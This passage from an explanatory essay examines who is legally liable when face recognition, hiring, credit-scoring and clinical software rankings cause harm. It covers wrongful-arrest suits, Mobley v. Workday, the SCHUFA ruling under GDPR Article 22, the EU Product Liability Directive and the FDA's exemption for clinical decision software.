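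A department that gets its results from elsewhere may also have little idea how reliable they are. Jason Killinger's lawsuit in Reno, Nevada, concerns his arrest after a casino's face recognition system matched him with a man banned from the premises. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports that the casino's security director testified that about 10% of the system's alerts were false, while a former guard swore that the figure was closer to 50%. The guard described one false alert to which the system had given a confidence of at least 99.7%. An officer who believed that even 10% of alerts were false would have good reason to make some checks, and could hardly treat an alert as an identification if the figure were 50%. The casino has settled with Killinger, whose lawyers argue that the city is liable because it trained its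 officers inadequately.

Responsibility is even more spread out in the case of Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An investigator at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched a database run by the Pinellas County sheriff, and an officer from the Jacksonville Beach police applied for the warrant. Biometric Update puts the database at about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving-licence photographs, open to 221 agencies.

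Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. According to his complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, the software had only "included him in a list of possible matches". His lawyers allege that the Jacksonville Beach officer treated this as a near-certain identification, left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application and ignored a report that the suspect was a regular customer. The ACLU of Florida says a search of licence-plate cameras had found no sign of Dillon's car near the restaurant.

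The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, but the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) does not. Neither names Idemia, the company whose algorithms the database uses. The Pinellas office says that its results are never "matches" and that failures to investigate are "a people problem". "A people problem" fairly describes what the Jacksonville Beach officer allegedly did, but it would be a better defence of the database if agencies with access had to show that their staff could use it properly.

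Nobody knows how often such arrests happen. Writing for the ACLU in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, Yu and Wessler count Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother arrested on a Maryland warrant, as the fourteenth person known to have been wrongfully arrested this way in the United States. Reason reports that by June 2026 the ACLU had identified at least 15 cases since 2019. These are only the cases that came to light. A suspect who had no time card or bank record to prove an alibi might have pleaded guilty or gone to prison. There is also no reliable count of American face searches, so these cases can't be used to calculate an error rate.

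Official error rates can mislead too. According to Eurasia Review, a Western Australian police trial of live face recognition scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The published rate of incorrect alerts was 0.0009%, calculated as a share of all faces scanned. But an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know the share of alerts that are wrong, which was 8/209, or about 3.8%.

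### Is hiring software the employer's agent?

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main American test of whether a provider is legally responsible for its rankings. Workday sells software that large employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley, who is black, over 40 and has disabilities, sued the company in 2023 after 80 to 100 rejections, according to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*.

Federal discrimination law mainly regulates employers, and Workday was not going to employ the applicant suing it. His lawyers argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent, since the statutes treat an employer's agent as an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin accepted this theory as legally possible. On this reasoning, a company can be liable for how it screens applicants if employers hand over to it their traditional job of rejecting some and advancing others. The maker of an ordinary spreadsheet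 would not be an agent just because a recruiter used it to sort names.

Lin rejected a second theory, that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. Most of the remaining claims were about disparate impact. In such a case, the applicants first have to show that a particular practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. The defendant can then try to justify the practice. Under the law on race and sex discrimination, for example, it can do so by showing that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants don't have to prove a prejudiced motive, so their claim can succeed even if the software's designers had none.

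Mobley's own rejections are weak evidence of such an effect. Even without discrimination, if an average application had a 3% chance of success, someone who applied for 100 jobs would be rejected for all of them about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). At 1%, it would happen about 37% of the time. Group figures can be much stronger evidence. Suppose 10,000 applications from people under 40 lead to 300 interviews, and 10,000 equally good ones from people over 40 lead to 200. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large.

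In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified the age claims as a collective action, which allows applicants aged 40 and over to opt in to a single case. Workday had objected that the applicants applied for different jobs with different employers, but Lin thought they shared a central question, whether Workday's recommendation system had a disparate impact on older applicants. The order did not decide that question, and a court can reverse a preliminary certification after seeing more evidence.

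In June 2026, CNA reported, Lin refused to dismiss most of the newer claims. Workday had argued that California's discrimination laws don't protect people outside the state who apply for jobs elsewhere. Lin held that the laws could apply because Workday had allegedly taken part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities through indirect signs, such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. ITPro says the ruling allows a class action to go ahead, but CNA still describes the case as a proposed class action.

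Workday calls the claims false. It told ITPro that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers "maintain full control" of hiring. It also says that the software uses only applicants' qualifications, not their race, age or disability, and that the company rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups.

The first point would be good if every recruiter read every application and used Workday's output as one opinion among several. It would be much weaker if employers let the software reject people automatically or never looked at applicants below a cut-off. No court has yet made findings on which of these happened, or on how far Workday's design, rather than its customers' settings, determined it. The second point doesn't defeat the disability claim, because a gap in employment can look like a matter of qualifications and still be more common among people who have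 been ill.

So far, Lin has decided which claims can proceed. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates or that the company is liable. Similar cases have been few, and experts told CNA this may be partly because many applicants don't know when an employer has used AI.

### When the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union held the provider responsible on different grounds in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German company that gives banks scores estimating how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method only in general terms, and argued that the weights were a trade secret and that its customers made the actual decisions.

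Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a bank "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into a contract. SCHUFA, the German credit agency that produced the score, had argued that it was only preparation for a decision made by a person at the bank. The referring German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

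The Court was concerned that people would otherwise lose their protection, because the bank making the decision might not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, would claim not to have decided anything. A recruiter who can't tell an applicant why he came 150th is in the same position as the bank.

The judgment does not prohibit scoring. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the decision is based on contract or consent, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The right to human intervention is valuable only if the reviewer can reach a different decision.

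The Court gave no percentage to define how strongly a user must draw on a score. Frequent agreement with the score suggests reliance but doesn't prove it, since a good loan officer would refuse many of the same people without seeing a score. Comparing decisions made with and without the score would give better evidence. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, so they don't seem to have drawn strongly on the grades. Wilson and colleagues' volunteers came much closer to doing so, following a completely one-sided AI about 90% of the time.

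A cut-off may be the clearest case. If software ranks 200 applicants and the recruiter reads ten applications, she judges those ten herself, but the other 190 applicants are denied an interview because of their scores. It would be odd to count her reading of ten applications as human involvement in rejecting people whose applications she never read. The Court did not rule on hiring software, though, and a different party might be responsible there. SCHUFA calculated scores on its own account and sold them, while an employer often runs the ranking software itself. The employer would then be the more obvious party to answer under Article 22.

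In February 2025, the Court ruled in another credit case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), that affected people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A copy of the algorithm is not enough if they can't understand it. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

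### Is a bad ranking a defective product?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which concerns compensation for injury, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. The manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it was not careless. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely.

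Suppose a hospital's software ranks possible diagnoses and, because of a fault, puts a treatable disease near the bottom. The doctor reads only the top three and misses it, and the patient suffers €100,000 of damage. Under the Directive, the manufacturer owes the patient the full amount even if a careful doctor would have read further, because someone else's act or omission doesn't reduce its liability. If national law assigns 40% of the fault to the hospital, the manufacturer can try to recover €40,000 from the hospital afterwards, but the patient doesn't have to wait for that to be settled.

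The patient's harder task is to show that the software was defective. A product is defective if it fails to provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect a diagnostic ranking to be right every time. A court might accept a system that misses 2% of cases and still find a defect in one that consistently misreads a common test result. The court has to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, so a claimant could argue that the manufacturer should have allowed for automation bias. According to the Directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so the manufacturer should find it harder to rely on a notice telling users to check everything.

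None of this would help the applicant ranked 150th. The Directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't count by themselves. Someone jailed after a false face match might get compensation under the Directive for a resulting psychiatric illness, but not for the loss of liberty itself.

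A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault and a wider range of harms. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

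The withdrawn directive might have done little for people harmed by rankings anyway. Its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a person then assessed it and acted. The Commission reasoned that the harm could be traced to the person's action in the usual way, so AI made causation no harder to prove. This reasoning is doubtful for a ranked list. A rejected applicant can easily trace the rejection to a recruiter, but would have trouble proving that the software kept the recruiter from seeing the application.

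### Software that a clinician can check

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software for health professionals from device regulation if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces. It must work with medical information about a patient or other medical knowledge, and it must support the professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Finally, it must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

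The first condition excludes most of the systems in the radiology experiments. A tool that suggests drugs based on published guidelines and a patient's record could qualify if it showed the clinician which guideline and which facts it used.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that offered a list of options, even in order of priority, could be exempt from regulation as a medical device, but software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment generally could not. The agency gave automation bias as a reason, and thought it more likely when a user sees only one answer or has to act quickly. This fits the finding that people defer more to a recommended action than to information.

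The FDA relaxed that position in January 2026. Its revised guidance says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided that the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible because padding a list with unsuitable treatments would not help anyone think. But the provider has to judge that only one option is appropriate, and if that judgement is wrong, the clinician sees no alternative that might prompt doubt.

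A clinician using a ranked list can review the basis only for the diagnoses on it. The legal test also depends on what the software enables and what its maker intends. It does not require evidence that busy clinicians actually review the basis, or that they catch errors when they do. The FDA does not review exempt software before it goes on sale, so more depends on clinicians.

Even when software falls outside device regulation, the question of who is liable for harm to a patient remains open. A doctor still has to meet the professional standard of care, and the mock-juror studies suggest that ignoring an AI's correct finding may count against a doctor who misses something.

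### What each rule assumes about the user

| Rule | Who answers | Assumption about checking |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment lawsuits | The detective, and sometimes the city | The detective can look for evidence beyond the match |
| US discrimination law, on Mobley's theory | The employer and the provider | An employer's power to overrule the software need not protect the provider |
| GDPR Article 22 after *SCHUFA* | Whoever produces the score, if the user draws strongly on it | The user may be able to check, but what counts is how far the score decides the outcome |
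| Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer | A user may fail to check, and the victim should not bear the cost |
| FDA exemption | Nobody is liable under it, but the provider avoids device regulation | A clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it independently |

The FDA exemption relies most on the user, and the evidence about explanations gives limited support for that. The Fourth Amendment cases also expect a lot of the user, but with better reason. A detective can telephone a suspect's employer without understanding the software or being good at comparing faces. Ordinary records supported the alibis of Osorio, Richardson and Lipps.

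The test in *SCHUFA* comes closest to what the experiments measure, which is how much the output changes the decision. This makes it harder for a company to avoid responsibility by putting a person at the end of the process, but it also makes the law less predictable. The same score could count as an automated decision at a bank that almost always follows it, but only as information at a bank that often departs from it. A provider that sells to both banks may not know how closely each one follows the score.

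The AI Act will divide oversight duties between the provider and the deployer once those duties apply. A breach could also help an injured person's claim under the Product Liability Directive. If a product violates mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, a court must presume that the product is defective unless the manufacturer rebuts that presumption. A provider that never made effective oversight possible could then find it harder to defend itself by blaming the doctor who failed to oversee the system.
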